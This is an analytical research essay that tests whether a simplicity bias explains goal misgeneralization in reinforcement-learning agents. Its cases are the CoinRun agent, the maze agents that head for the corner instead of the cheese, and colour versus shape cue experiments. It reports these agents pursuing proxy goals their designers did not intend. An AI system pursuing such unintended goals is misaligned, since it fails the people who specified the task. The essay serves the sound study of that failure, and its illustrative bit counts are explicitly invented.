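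The two baselines measure different things, so they do not conflict. Unlike the trained agent, the crude policy can neither see the coin nor dodge, and either difference could explain the gap that Armstrong and colleagues found. Making the coin invisible leaves the monsters and the lava where they were, so better dodging does not explain why the rate was lower when the coin was visible. Armstrong and colleagues note that their scores look quite different from those of Langosco and colleagues. A member of Langosco's team confirmed to them that the two groups had used different baselines and that the new scoring method was reasonable.

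On this evidence, the agent mostly runs right and is slightly affected by the coin. We do not know why the coin affects it. The agent might be weakly attracted to coins, or it might react to a coin as it would to some other object and happen to land on it more often.

If the attraction is real, the simplicity hypothesis is too coarse, because it assumes the agent adopts one goal and drops the rest. Brown and Young's description of their maze agents allows for mixtures of goals. They score how strongly a particular agent pursues each object, fitting the scores to some of the agent's choices between pairs of objects. The scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often in 89.73% of the held-out pairs. Described this way, the CoinRun agent could have a high score for going right and a small one for the coin. A ranking by description length would then have to predict the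 relative size of the scores, and nobody has worked out how.

### A network that can detect coins

Another possible reason for the agent's behaviour is that its network never learned to recognize coins. If so, the agent could not have adopted the goal of reaching the coin, and the length of that goal's description would have little to do with why.

Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) examined the internals of a CoinRun agent in *Understanding RL Vision*, before anyone had reported the misgeneralization. They trained the agent with PPO for about 2 billion steps, ten times as many as Langosco and colleagues used, on levels where the coin was at the end. It failed on about 1 level in 200. They then reduced the activity in the third of its five image-processing layers to a small number of recurring patterns, or features, and found which parts of images produced each feature most strongly.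 One feature responded to coins, and others responded to buzzsaws, enemies and long left-facing walls like the one at the end of a level.

They also measured how much each feature raised or lowered the critic's estimate, and found that coins usually raised it. Once, the estimate jumped from 95% to 98% for a single step because the network mistook a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, which happened to be next to a wall, for a coin.

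The researchers who discovered the CoinRun failure downloaded this network and ran it on levels with the coin moved. Like their own agent, it went on to the right-hand end unless it happened to run into the coin. The network had trained on a slightly different version of the game, so the test levels differed from its training levels in more than the coin's position. But its behaviour rules out the simplest version of the objection, because it shows that an agent can have a coin detector, and a critic that responds to coins with higher value estimates, and still run past the coin.

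A toy example from Hilton and colleagues explains much of why the coin raises one critic's estimate and makes no difference to another's. Suppose the estimate should rise by 2% when the end of the level comes into view. A coin and a long wall always appear there together, so the network can add 1% for each, or add 3% for the coin and subtract 1% for the wall. Both solutions fit the training levels equally well. The same logic allows a third solution, which adds 2% for the wall and nothing for the coin. On a test level with a coin in the middle and no wall in view, the three solutions would raise the estimate by 1%, 3% and 0%. The coin's effect on training levels is therefore a poor guide to its effect when it appears alone.

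*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* applied Hilton's tools to the levels with moved coins and found that the coin generally no longer raised the agent's value estimate. It found no feature there that responded only to coins, though several responded to coins along with something else, such as buzzsaws or coloured ground. The paper calls this part of its results inconclusive. One reason for caution is that it used the altered levels both to select the features and to measure their influence, so the selection could have missed a coin feature that had become less influential.

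Trinh and colleagues go further and suggest that their agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all. They trained two helpers, on levels with the coin moved, to decide at each step whether the agent or an expert should act. The helper that received the raw image called on the expert 11.4% of the time when a coin was present and never when it was absent. The helper that received only the agent's internal representation of the image called on the expert 6.1% of the time with a coin present and 13.4% without one. This second helper mostly called on the expert near ledges, where coins had often been in its training levels. Trinh and colleagues infer that it received no information about the coin.

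That evidence is indirect, because a helper may do well enough by watching for ledges and never learn to use a faint trace of the coin. A probe trained to read the coin's position from the same activity would be a more direct check. "Not at all" is also hard to reconcile with the invisible-coin baseline, unless the two agents differ. Still, Trinh's and Hilton's findings can both be right. Hilton's coin feature is in a middle layer, while Trinh and colleagues used a representation from close to the output. A network could detect coins in its middle layers and discard the information before it chooses an action.

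Hilton and colleagues found that coins never appeared in the left half of the image during training, because the agent is always in the centre and the coin was always to its right. No agent trained this way has practised going left for a coin, which limits what we can conclude when an agent leaves a coin behind. The agent that jumped at the wall with the coin behind it clearly did not have the goal "reach the coin, wherever it is", but it might have had the goal "approach coins that are ahead". The levels on which it runs past a coin in front of it are better evidence.

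Hilton and colleagues also had a method that could settle how much the actor depends on the coin. They altered the network's weights to remove its buzzsaw feature. The share of levels it failed because of buzzsaws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, and its other failures hardly changed. They did the same for enemies moving left, but not for coins. If the actor simply runs right, removing the coin feature should make almost no difference on the training levels.

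At least one network had the coin's position more or less ready to use, so the right-hand column of the table applies to that network. "Move right" still ranks first in that column.

### Simple in terms of its actions

Koch and colleagues explain the result by this kind of simplicity. They hypothesize that training favors the policy of running to the end because it is "simple in terms of its action space", as the agent only has to keep heading right. The action space is the set of actions an agent can take. Hilton's agent has nine, including right, left, up and the diagonals, so it can go right mostly by repeating one action, with a jump when something is in the way. A policy that seeks the coin has to choose between left and right depending on where the coin is.

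Koch and colleagues offered this explanation after the result and did not test it. Like the 2022 version, their paper lists what makes a proxy likely, but simplicity is only one item, and the list does not rank the goals in CoinRun. They also observe that the agent could have identified the true reward by "a simple feature in its input space", the yellow coin. The coin is a simple feature of what the agent sees and going right is a simple behavior, but their account gives no basis for predicting which kind of simplicity would determine the goal it learns.

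The 2022 version omits the sentence about the action space and describes the proxy only as apparently easier for the agent to learn, which is closer to a claim about early learnability. Armstrong and colleagues are less careful. They state that an AI "selects the simplest goal compatible with the data", but the paper they cite for this, *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, is about classifiers.

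Ranking goals by description length partly fixes the fault, because "right" stays in first place under a reasonable change of vocabulary. The fix is incomplete because anyone who counts the words today already knows what the agent did. But the count could have come out differently, as it does in the maze, and it would be hard to devise a natural description language in which "right" is longer than "find the coin and go to it".

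The simplicity hypothesis gives "move right" a probability of 84% to 93% with the invented numbers, compared with 25% for a blind guess among four candidates. Seeing an agent move right therefore raises the odds of simplicity against blind guessing by a factor of about 3.5. The agents of Hilton, Armstrong and Trinh make the result more reliable, since they come from separate training runs and Hilton's has a different network design. They add less support for simplicity than the same number of independent results would, because they all learned from the same kind of level, and whatever made the first agent move right probably affected the others too.

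Comparison with blind guessing is also a weak test of the simplicity hypothesis. An agent that starts at the left and happens to favour going right will reach some coins long before it has learned what a coin is. Early learnability therefore also predicts that the agent will learn to move right, with about the same confidence, so the factor comparing simplicity with early learnability is close to 1. Salience fits the critic, which seems to rely on the large wall, better than it fits the actor. Running right requires no cue to mark the destination, and the actor kept running after it had passed the most prominent cue on the screen.

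## Is heading for the corner the simplest explanation of the maze training levels?

Accounts of goal misgeneralization often mention a maze agent that learned to go to the top right corner instead of the cheese, but they tend to merge two experiments. In the fixed-corner experiment, Langosco and colleagues put the cheese in the top right square of every training maze. In the 5-by-5 experiment, they put it on a random open square in the top right 5-by-5 block. In both experiments, the cheese could be anywhere in the test mazes.

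"Go to the corner" fits the training levels perfectly only in the fixed-corner experiment. The fixed-corner agent ignored the cheese in the test and went to the corner. The 5-by-5 agent sometimes went to the corner and sometimes to the cheese. Most of what researchers know about the 5-by-5 agent comes from *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023).

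### The agent has to find the corner too

In the fixed-corner experiment, reaching the corner and reaching the cheese both earn full reward on every training level. Both also require path-finding, because the mazes have no loops. There is only one direct route between any two squares, and an agent that just kept moving up and right would soon hit a dead end. Path-finding therefore adds the same complexity to both goals, so it doesn't affect which is simpler.

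The corner goal's lead of 16 to 1 (8 bits against 12) depended on a ready-made word for the corner, which makes sense only if the corner is always in the same place. But the mazes vary in size, up to 25 by 25 squares, and padding surrounds the smaller ones, so the top right square of the maze appears at different places in the image the agent receives. If the agent has to find the corner as well, that goal also takes 12 bits, and the two goals tie.

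The corner may even be harder to find than the cheese. The network is convolutional, meaning its layers apply the same small filters across the whole image. The cheese looks much the same wherever it is, so a filter can probably pick it out. A square is the corner only if no more of the maze lies above it or to its right, and checking that takes information from a wider area. On this view, the language has a word for the cheese's position but not for the corner's, and the odds become 16 to 1 in favour of the cheese.

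These three rankings predict that 94%, 50% and 6% of fixed-corner agents will head for the corner. If we have no reason to prefer one ranking, we average them and expect 50%, the same as a blind guess between the two goals. The agent did head for the corner, but this is not evidence for or against simplicity compared with blind guessing.

The cheese was in the corner on every training level, so the agent could have found the corner by looking for the yellow patch. It evidently learned another way to find it, since it still reached the corner when the cheese was elsewhere.

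### When the corner no longer earns full reward

In the 5-by-5 experiment, an agent that walks to the corner and stays there misses some of the cheese. As an invented example, suppose 16 of the block's 25 squares are open and the route to the corner crosses 7 of them. The agent would collect the cheese on 7 of 16 levels, or 44%. Monte MacDiarmid, one of Mini's co-authors, plotted how often the real agent found the cheese at each position relative to the corner, and its performance within the training block was perfect.

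"Go to the corner" fails in training, so it is not a candidate in this experiment. Two goals that do earn full reward are reaching the cheese wherever it is, and heading for the corner but turning to the cheese when it is near. Describing the mixed goal takes two words for the corner, one for the condition "near", and everything needed to describe the cheese goal.

| Goal | Cheese has to be found | Cheese position is a word | Full reward in training |
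|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the corner | 8 bits | 8 bits | No |
| Reach the cheese | 12 bits | 8 bits | Yes |
| Head for the corner, but turn to the cheese when it is near | 24 bits | 20 bits | Yes |

Reaching the cheese is 12 bits shorter than the mixed goal under both vocabularies, which gives odds of 2^12, or 4,096 to 1, in its favor. If the agent also has to find the corner, the gap widens to 16 bits. The agent has no memory, so if it went to the block and searched square by square, it could not keep track of which squares it had already tried. The extra steps themselves would lose little reward, since 20 of them reduce a reward of 10 by only about 0.2.

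So simplicity clearly predicts here, unlike in the fixed-corner experiment, that the agent will seek the cheese wherever it is. But Langosco and colleagues found, "somewhat surprisingly", that agents kept using the corner as a proxy after it had become imperfect.

### How the 5-by-5 agent chooses

Mini and colleagues ran the agent on 10,000 random mazes. They kept only those with a decision square, where the routes to the cheese and the corner separate, because in the others the agent doesn't have to choose. They also discarded mazes with the cheese inside the training block, so the remaining levels were unlike those in training. The agent reached the cheese in about 71% of the 5,239 runs that were left.

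They then used logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the probability of an outcome from several measurements, to predict whether the agent would reach the cheese. They settled on three distances:

- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top right square;
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese;
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese.

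An increase in any of the three distances made the agent less likely to reach the cheese. Predictions based on these distances were right for 82.4% of the mazes held back for testing, compared with 71.4% for always predicting the cheese, which is a little over a third fewer errors. This is good evidence that the agent's choice depends on the layout of the maze rather than being a random pick between two goals.

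The distance from the cheese to the corner matters most. Without it, accuracy falls to 75.9%. *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, a 2023 forum post by Turner, Grietzer and colleagues, reported many of these results before the paper did and gives two examples. In one maze the agent detours four squares to reach cheese near the corner, while in another it passes up cheese that is only two squares off its route but farther from the corner. The cheese attracts the agent more when it is in or near the places where it appeared in training. MacDiarmid's plots show the same pattern, though he cautions that they are not direct evidence of causation.

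The straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese is a more surprising influence. An agent that cared only about discounted reward would count steps, because walls make the straight-line distance irrelevant to how long the walk takes. Yet this distance helped to predict the agent's choices even after Mini and colleagues controlled for the number of steps, possibly because cheese that is close on the screen is more prominent. Alexander Turner, who supervised the project, had proposed looking for this effect before the work began.

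The effect of straight-line distance is also the least certain of the three. Straight-line distance and number of steps from the decision square have a correlation of 0.886, so their effects are hard to separate, and dropping straight-line distance reduces accuracy only from 82.4% to 81.7%. In a comment under the forum post, Turner acknowledged that it did not help in some of the regressions on a second set of 10,000 runs. Mini and colleagues are confident that the number of steps influences the agent but more cautious about straight-line distance.

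Their appendix repeats the regression for agents that Langosco and colleagues trained with the cheese in blocks of other sizes, from 3 by 3 to 15 by 15. Each regression uses only about 550 mazes. All 13 agents were less likely to seek the cheese when it was farther from the corner or took more steps to reach. A greater straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese had the same effect in nine agents, no effect in three, and the opposite effect in one.

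### The cheese inside the network

The 5-by-5 agent's network has 3.5 million weights and 15 convolutional layers. About halfway through, it represents the image in 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers. Mini and colleagues found eleven channels whose positive values follow the cheese as it moves around the maze.

The researchers tested whether the channels affect the agent's choices by conveying the cheese's position. They replaced the values in all eleven channels with values from another maze. When the cheese in the other maze was in a different place, the agent's most probable action at the decision square changed in 40% of 200 mazes. When it was in the same place, the action changed in 11%. That figure should have been zero if the channels conveyed only the cheese's position, so they must also carry other information. The contrast was weaker when averaged over every open square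 of 30 mazes, where action probabilities changed by 1.26% with the cheese in a random place and by 0.88% with it in the same place.

When Mini and colleagues set a single value in channel 55, one of the eleven channels, to +5.5, the agent often walked to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. The edit worked less well for places far from the usual route to the top right corner. Editing all eleven channels worked slightly better, and moving the real cheese worked better still, which suggests that other parts of the network also track the cheese.

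A reader of the forum post asked why channel 55 should count as part of the agent's motivation, when it might only encode a belief about where the cheese is. Turner replied that he used "motivation" as shorthand for whatever part of the computation draws the agent towards the cheese. The distinction matters little for ranking the goals, because either way the cheese's position is available halfway through the network. That supports ranking them in a vocabulary that has a word for the cheese's position. However, the evidence comes from a network that had already trained on finding cheese.

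Mini and colleagues also tested whether the cheese and the corner influence the agent separately. They recorded the network's activity in a maze with and without cheese, then subtracted the difference from its activity as the agent moved around. This made the agent mostly ignore the cheese. They then compared a maze that had an open path to the extreme top right with one that didn't, and adding that difference drew the agent more strongly to the corner. Both changes worked when applied together, so the two influences seem to be at least partly separate. However, adding the cheese difference did not increase cheese-seeking, and subtracting the corner difference did not make the agent avoid the corner.

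*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network*, a 2023 student project on the same agent, examined the last convolutional layer, where many channels indicate a direction to move. Following these directions led to the cheese when it was in the training block, but often led to the top right when the cheese was elsewhere. As in CoinRun, the network can evidently detect the object that earns the reward and still send the agent somewhere else.

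### Does reward select the policy and simplicity break the tie?

In the comments under the forum post, Turner used these results to argue against a common view that training first selects the policies that earn the most reward, and inductive biases then act as "tie breakers" among them. He argued that if reward took first priority, the 5-by-5 experiment should have produced an agent that always goes to the cheese, since going to the corner often earns nothing. Instead, the agent does not reliably go to either. Turner accepts that the view works for the fixed-corner experiment, where both goals earn full reward and nobody knew in advance which one the agent would learn. He thinks it is wrong for the 5-by-5 agent, because that agent learned several goals, each active in different situations, and not all of them would maximize reward on their own.

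Another commenter asked whether anyone believes that reward takes strict priority and inductive biases only break exact ties. If that were true, training would nearly always select a network that memorized its training data, and the commenter had never seen anyone predict that. For example, an agent that had stored the best route through each of 100,000 training mazes would earn slightly more reward than one that navigates by a general rule and occasionally takes a wrong turn. Inductive biases must therefore do more than break exact ties.

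The reply refutes the strict version, but a looser version is harder to reject. The simplicity hypothesis itself uses simplicity to break ties between goals, but it allows for a small loss of reward, so it does not automatically favor memorization.

Turner's argument also has a gap. The view he argues against ranks policies by the reward they earn in training, which doesn't depend on what they do in the test mazes. A policy that goes to the cheese only when the cheese is in the top right block earns as much in training as one that always goes to the cheese. The 5-by-5 agent behaves roughly like this, so its failures in the test are compatible with ranking policies by reward first.

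Turner's evidence counts more against the claim that agents adopt the simplest goal than against the claim that reward comes first. Reaching the cheese wherever it is and the mixed goal both earn full reward on the training levels, so simplicity is supposed to break the tie. The table gives odds of 4,096 to 1 against the mixed goal, but the agent's behaviour is much closer to it.

### One goal or several

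Allowing the agent to have more than one goal doesn't rescue the simplicity hypothesis. The hypothesis would then predict the simplest collection of goals that fits the training levels, but a collection that contains the cheese goal and something else takes more bits to describe than the cheese goal alone, whether we call it one complicated goal or two simple ones.

The agent's actual mixture of goals probably takes longer to describe than the one in the table. Giving each goal a fixed strength, as Brown and Young did with the objects in their mazes, would not describe it accurately, because how strongly the cheese attracts the agent depends on where the cheese is. Discounting would make distant cheese only slightly less attractive. At 0.999 per step, cheese 20 steps farther away loses about 2% of its value, which would change the agent's choice only if it valued the cheese and the corner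 almost equally. In some mazes, the agent goes to neither. In the forum post, the researchers concede that they first treated such cases as exceptions, and later decided that the agent's goals are "richer" than the cheese plus the corner.

A better defence is to question the table's assumption that a path-finding routine is equally long whatever the destination. In training, the agent always started at the bottom left and only had to reach the top right, so a routine for that route alone could be shorter than a general one. Suppose that a general routine takes 60 bits, one that leads only to the top right takes 30, and a short-range routine for approaching nearby cheese takes 10. Locating the cheese takes 8 bits under either goal. Reaching the cheese anywhere then takes 60 + 8 = 68 bits, while the mixed goal takes 30 + 10 + 8 + 4 = 52, where the 4 bits are for the condition "near". The mixed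 goal is now 16 bits shorter, and simplicity predicts roughly what the agent does.

These numbers are also invented, and they may be wrong. In a maze without loops, you can find the route by repeatedly blocking off every dead end except the start and the destination. This method works equally well for any destination, so a general routine need not be longer than one for a single destination. But a network with 15 convolutional layers may not be able to repeat this step often enough for a large maze, and may have learned something more limited.

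The redirection experiments offer some support for the more limited routine. Both the edited values and the real cheese attracted the agent less when they were far from the route to the top right corner. But the edits increased the agent's chance of reaching a square at every distance Mini and colleagues tested, so its navigation is not confined to that route. Weaker navigation and a weaker attraction to distant cheese would also produce much the same behavior.

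This defence shifts the hypothesis from goals to policies. "Reach the cheese" is the simpler goal, but a policy that pursues it everywhere may be more complex than one that pursues it only near the top right. Nobody seems to have measured the complexity of either policy for this agent, and the defence was proposed after the result was known. One test would be to train a separate network on each policy and compare the two, as suggested for the coin. Until then, the 5-by-5 experiment counts against the claim that agents adopt the simplest goal, but doesn't settle whether they adopt the simplest policy.

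The agents with the smallest training blocks fit the accounts of policies and goals less well than they first appear to. Mini and colleagues left the 1-by-1 and 2-by-2 agents out of their regressions because neither pursued cheese outside the top right 5-by-5 region. The 1-by-1 agent is the fixed-corner agent, so going to the corner earned it full reward. In a 2-by-2 block, any route to the corner crosses at least two of the four squares, and some of the others may be walls, so going to the corner probably still earned most of the reward. The agents with blocks of 3 by 3 or larger did pursue cheese outside the 5-by-5 region. It looks as if agents learned to seek the cheese only when going to the corner no longer earned enough reward, and even then kept some attraction to the corner. But Mini and colleagues examined only one network for each block size, so with a different seed the change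 might have occurred at another size.

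## When the cues are colour and shape, does the simpler one win?

In the coin and cheese experiments, an object competes with a direction or a place. Langosco and colleagues also ran a maze experiment in which two properties of the same object compete. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line that could be anywhere in the maze, then tested it with a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, each in a random place. The agent occasionally got stuck in a corner, but it went for the gem 89% of the time (n = 102, excluding cases where it had to pass through the red line to reach the gem).

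This case is cleaner than the other two because neither goal favours a particular action, so the simplicity of the actions cannot decide between them. Both goals also need the same path-finding, so they differ only in how the agent recognizes its target. The reward does not settle whether the designers intended colour or shape, and Langosco and colleagues call the result goal misgeneralization only if the designers wanted the agent to collect lines.

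If the invented 16-word language has words for both YELLOW and LINE, the two goals tie at 12 bits each. To break the tie, we need evidence about which property is simpler for a neural network, and most of that evidence comes from image classifiers.

### Colour and shape in classifiers

Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, tested which cue a network uses when several predict the label equally well. Their images show simple figures on a black background that vary in colour, shape, scale and orientation. In the training set, each of three labels always goes with one colour, one shape, one scale and one orientation, so a network can get the label right from any one of these properties. The test images mix the properties up. If label 1 always meant a small red square in training, a network that gives label 1 to a large red ellipse is using colour.

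They trained a plain feedforward network, a ResNet and a vision transformer, and all three labelled almost every test image by colour. The ResNet also made some use of scale, shape and orientation, in that order. When the researchers removed colour as a competing cue, scale became the preferred cue. Ten runs with different initial weights gave much the same results.

Scimeca and colleagues explain this order by the complexity of the cues. They define a cue's Kolmogorov complexity as that of the simplest function that labels the data by that cue almost without error:

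K(cue) = min K(f), over all functions f with an error below δ

They used the number of weights in a ResNet as a stand-in for K. For each cue, they varied the network's width to find the smallest network that could learn the cue's labels with a training error below 1%.

| Cue, in order of preference | Weights needed |
|---|---|
| Colour | 1,200 |
| Scale | 4,600 |
| Shape | 17,600 |
| Orientation | More than 273,000 (no network they tried was large enough) |

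The two orders match. The ranking also isn't circular, because it comes from networks that learned one cue at a time. But the counts come from trained networks, so they may partly reflect how easily a network learns each cue. We also can't get usable odds by treating the counts as bits, because even at one bit per weight, colour would beat shape by 2^16,400 to 1.

Scimeca and colleagues also examined how much of parameter space each cue's solutions occupy. They took a network that relied on one cue, shifted its weights in a random direction, retrained it on the ambiguous images, and recorded how large a shift it took to make the network switch cues. This is close to the experiment that Stefan and Julian later proposed for agents. Networks that started near a colour solution returned to colour even after large shifts, while those that started near other solutions gradually switched to colour.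 By this measure the order was colour, shape, scale, orientation, with shape and scale swapped. They also traced a path of near-perfect solutions from a colour network to an orientation network, and most of the networks along it relied on colour.

They conclude that solutions based on the preferred cues are far more abundant. This fits the parameter-function map's bias towards simple functions, but the evidence is indirect. They measured how far a network could be moved from a solution and still return to it when retrained, which is not the same as the volume of parameter space the solution occupies. The measurements also come from only one kind of network.

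If the ranking carries over to the maze, the agent should follow colour, and it did. But in the same study, networks preferred ethnicity to gender and gender to age on photographs of faces, and none of the three cues fully accounted for their accuracy. Scimeca and colleagues suspect that the networks also used a cue nobody had labelled, so a list of candidate cues that looks complete to a person may leave out the one a network uses.

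### Changing how strongly a network favours simple functions

If simplicity bias causes a network to choose colour, weakening the bias should change the choice. Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, tested this on handwritten digits. They put a column of pixels beside each digit, all in one shade of grey, which they call the image's colour. Both the digit and the shade indicated the number the network had to output, except in 3% of the training images, where the shade was random. This made the digit the slightly more reliable cue.

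Teney and colleagues controlled the bias with a constant α, which multiplies the input to each layer's activation function φ, so that a layer computes φ(α(Wx + b)). For some activation functions, such as tanh and sine, a larger α makes a network with random weights compute more complex functions. They trained networks with different values of α and tested them on images where only the shade, or only the digit, indicated the answer. Networks with a small α relied on the shade. Accuracy on the digit peaked at an intermediate α and fell beyond it. Teney and colleagues explain the peak as the best match between the complexity the network is biased toward and the complexity of reading digits.

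This is better evidence of cause than a correlation between preference and complexity, because the images and labels stayed the same while the network's built-in bias changed. Early learnability may still explain some of the result. Teney and colleagues say α has no side effects on optimization, but a larger α also makes each weight change alter the network's output more, so it may change the order in which the network learns the cues. The "colour" in this experiment is also a block of grey that a network can read from a few fixed pixels. It is separate from the digit, whereas yellow is a property of the line.

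The result also means that a prediction based on simplicity has to specify the network's architecture. Teney and colleagues found that ReLU activations, which set negative values to zero, and residual connections, which let a layer's input bypass it, both push networks towards simple functions. The maze agents use the convolutional IMPALA architecture, which has both, so they should have a fairly strong simplicity bias.

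### What the maze agent could see

*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) began by rerunning the yellow-line experiment with its original code. The agents again went for the yellow gem, but the researchers noticed that the line and the gem were often missing from the images the agents received. The game draws each maze at 512 by 512 pixels and shrinks it to 64 by 64 before the agent receives it, which leaves each square in the largest mazes only two or three pixels wide. In a sample of 100 levels, the line vanished about half the time and the gem about a fifth of the time. When visible, they took up between one and four pixels.

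The 89% is weaker evidence of a preference than it looks, because the agent often couldn't see the red line. The gem is visible 80% of the time and the line 50%. An agent with no preference, which goes to whichever object it can see and picks at random when it sees both or neither, would choose the gem roughly 65% of the time (50% plus half of the 30-point difference in visibility). The sampling error on 102 cases is about 3 percentage points, so the difference in visibility alone does not explain the 89%, and the agent probably did prefer the gem.

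The shrinking also undermines the comparison between the two goals. A diagonal line made of one or two pixels has hardly any shape, but its colour can still be visible. In large mazes, an agent looking for a line would often have failed to recognize one, while an agent looking for colour would have done better. So "go to the line" may not have earned enough reward in training to count as a candidate.

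Ramanauskas and Şimşek built a simpler version to remove these differences. The mazes are all 5 by 5 squares and have no dead ends, so the agent can always reach one object without crossing the other. The line and the gem are pure colours, whereas in the original they were slightly different shades of yellow. Training takes 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours, and the researchers trained over 1,000 agents and tested them on more than 10 million runs. Agents heading for one object stepped on the other by accident about 20% of the time, so the researchers count a choice rate of 80% as a full preference. The first agent they trained on the yellow line again preferred the yellow gem to the red line.

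### One colour channel at a time

An agent receives each image as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Pure yellow has the maximum value in the red and green channels and zero in the blue. In training, the agent only has to tell the line from the walls and floor, and a single channel can be enough for that. It never has to tell yellow from red, or a line from a gem.

This adds candidate goals such as "go to whatever is bright in the green channel". The table shows what each channel contains in three black-background tests of agents trained on a yellow line.

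| Objects in the test | In the red channel | In the green channel |
|---|---|---|
| Red line and yellow gem | Both | Gem only |
| Green line and yellow gem | Gem only | Both |
| Red line and green line | Red line only | Green line only |

Ramanauskas and Şimşek first trained 100 agents on the yellow line with textured backgrounds, changing only the seed. Given a red line and a yellow gem, most of them strongly preferred the gem, and several had no preference. With a green line instead of the red one, many of the same agents preferred the line, while others still went for the gem. An agent that simply sought yellow things would have chosen the gem both times.

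They propose that agents that detect the yellow line mainly through the green channel prefer the green line, while those that use the red channel prefer the gem. They suspect that red and green lines gave different results because the background textures are unevenly distributed over the channels. When they trained 100 new agents on black backgrounds, the two lines gave much more similar results, which supports this explanation.

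A red line and a green line have the same shape, so an agent's choice between them depends only on the colour channel. The black-background agents split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference, so they had probably learned to use both channels. Ramanauskas and Şimşek then used each agent's preference between the lines to predict its preference between the yellow gem and the red line. Channel preference accounted for 56% of the variation between agents (R² = 0.56), a looser fit than they had expected. Chance in the test levels can explain little of the rest, because each preference was measured over 1,000 levels and has a sampling error of at most 1.6 percentage points.

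One agent far from the regression line preferred the green line to the red line, and the red line to the yellow gem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that it had learned the shape and also preferred green, but less strongly than it preferred lines.

They conclude that the apparent preference for shape comes from an arbitrary choice of colour channel, which seems to understate the role of shape. A green line and a yellow gem are equally bright in the green channel, so an agent that relied only on brightness in that channel would have no reason to prefer the line. An agent that does prefer the line must be responding to another difference between the objects, such as shape or size. A better summary is that the channel determines which objects an agent can detect, and shape can then influence which of them it approaches.

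Another of their experiments supports this reading. They trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which is bright in all three channels, then gave them a choice between a white gem and a yellow line. Agents that followed colour should have chosen the gem. Only one, which they call Agent-439, strongly preferred the gem while still navigating well. If agents generally preferred colour to shape, the results should have been similar to those of the test with the yellow gem and the red line.

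### What a change of seed does to the prediction

The agents in each of these experiments differed only in their seeds, yet some competently pursued the green line and others the yellow gem. Under the simplicity hypothesis, a prior over functions predicts how often each goal should appear across training runs, not just which goal is most common. If the prior gives "follow colour" a probability of 94%, about 94 of 100 agents should follow colour, give or take two or three. If only 75 did, that would count against the prediction, even though most agents still followed colour. So would all 100 following colour, which has a probability of only about 0.2%.

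A test should therefore compare the spread across agents as well as the favourite. The 89% that Langosco and colleagues report doesn't measure that spread, because it is a share of test cases, not of agents. They also report consistent behaviour across several seeds, but a handful of runs reveals little about the spread. Scimeca and colleagues ran each network ten times, which would also usually miss a rare exception. If one run in 512 behaves differently, ten runs have about a 2% chance of including one.

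The spread also gives an estimate of the difference in complexity. If a share p of agents adopts one goal and the rest adopt another, and each extra bit halves a goal's probability, the difference is log₂(p / (1 − p)) bits. An even split gives 0 bits, and a split of 511 to 1 gives 9. But a single case is weak evidence, and Agent-439 is compatible with anything from about 6.5 to 14 bits. Ramanauskas and Şimşek also found it by searching their results for outliers on many measures, so they were likely to find an agent that was unique in some way.

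We can use the invented language to predict what the black-background agents will seek if we give it words for the colour channels instead of for YELLOW and LINE. Describing the goal of seeking whatever is bright in the red channel takes 12 bits, and so does the same goal for green. Seeking yellow takes 16 bits because the description needs both channels. Seeking a line might take 20 because the description must include how the bright pixels are arranged. If these are the only candidates, 48% of agents should use the red channel alone, 48% the green channel alone, and 3% both, while 0.2% should seek lines.

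This prediction fits the even split between red and green lines. But under it, only about 3% of agents would use both channels, which is too few to explain the many agents without a strong preference. Testing only which option agents favour would have missed this failure.

The white-line agents fit the simplicity prediction even worse. Three channels are now equally simple, so about 170 of the 512 agents should have relied on blue alone. Those agents would have gone for the white gem because they could detect it but not the yellow line. Only Agent-439 clearly did so. Ramanauskas and Şimşek also list two outliers that had no preference between a white line and a yellow one, apparently because they ignored blue. Most of the agents seem to have combined blue with at least one other channel.

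Counting words may be the wrong way to measure complexity here. It takes more words to describe a detector that uses three channels than one that uses a single channel. But a network starts with random weights on all three, and it can ignore a channel only if training brings those weights close to zero or makes their effects cancel. Ignoring a channel therefore puts more constraints on the weights than using it, so agents that use several channels should be common if the argument from free weights holds. That would fit the white-line agents, but it is an explanation after the fact, and nobody has measured how much of parameter space each kind of detector fills in these agents.

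Ramanauskas and Şimşek also report a result that they cannot explain. They trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, where the line is visible only in the red channel. They expected no goal misgeneralization, since the agents had no choice of channel. But when they offered a yellow line and a red gem, roughly half the agents pursued each. One possibility is that training never taught the agents how to respond to green in a target, so whether an agent avoided the yellow line depended on what remained of its random initial weights, and therefore on the seed.

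It is also unclear how much of the spread the argument from parameter space should explain, because it concerns only the weights, while the seed sets both the initial weights and the training levels. Training agents with different initial weights on the same sequence of levels would separate the effect of the weights from that of the levels.

### Is colour still the simpler cue?

Colour is simpler than shape in the classifiers of Scimeca and colleagues, by a measure they define and estimate. Those networks have to tell one colour from another, and they do so with few weights. The maze agents only need to tell an object from its surroundings, and "yellow" poorly describes what most of them learned. An agent that has learned to use the green channel will treat yellow, green and white objects as similar and may fail to notice a red one.

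A weaker claim still holds: a network can detect the brightness of a pixel in some channel more simply than the arrangement of several bright pixels. This explains why agents depend so much on the channels, but it doesn't imply that they ignore shape. Few of the white-line agents were drawn to the white gem, and shape outweighed colour in the maze agents that Brown and Young trained in 2026, with one seed per agent. Whether an agent seems to follow colour depends partly on the colours researchers choose for the test, because these determine how much the test objects overlap with the training target in each channel.

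The yellow-line experiment therefore gives the simplicity hypothesis little support. If goals are described using words for YELLOW and LINE, the hypothesis predicts a tie. If they are described using words for the channels, it correctly predicts that few agents will prefer the red line to the yellow gem, but is wrong about how many agents combine channels. The original result may also have a simpler explanation, which is that the line was often too small for its shape to be useful.

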